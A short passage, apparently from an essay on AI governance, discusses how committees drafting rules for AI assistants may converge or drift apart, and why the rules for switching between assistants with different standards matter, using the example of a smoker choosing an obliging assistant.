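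Their agreement might also depend on where they start. Participants within each of Tufano's markets came to agree while the markets moved further apart, and committees that begin with different drafts could do the same. Negotiators have some advantages over a person reflecting alone, since they can hear objections from people who started from different positions and can revise a written rule when it works badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect many AI systems with different standards rather than a single one for everybody. The smoker could then choose an assistant whose rules she approves of. But if she could change assistants instantly, she might switch to a more obliging one at four o'clock, so the rules for switching would matter as much as the rules each assistant followed.
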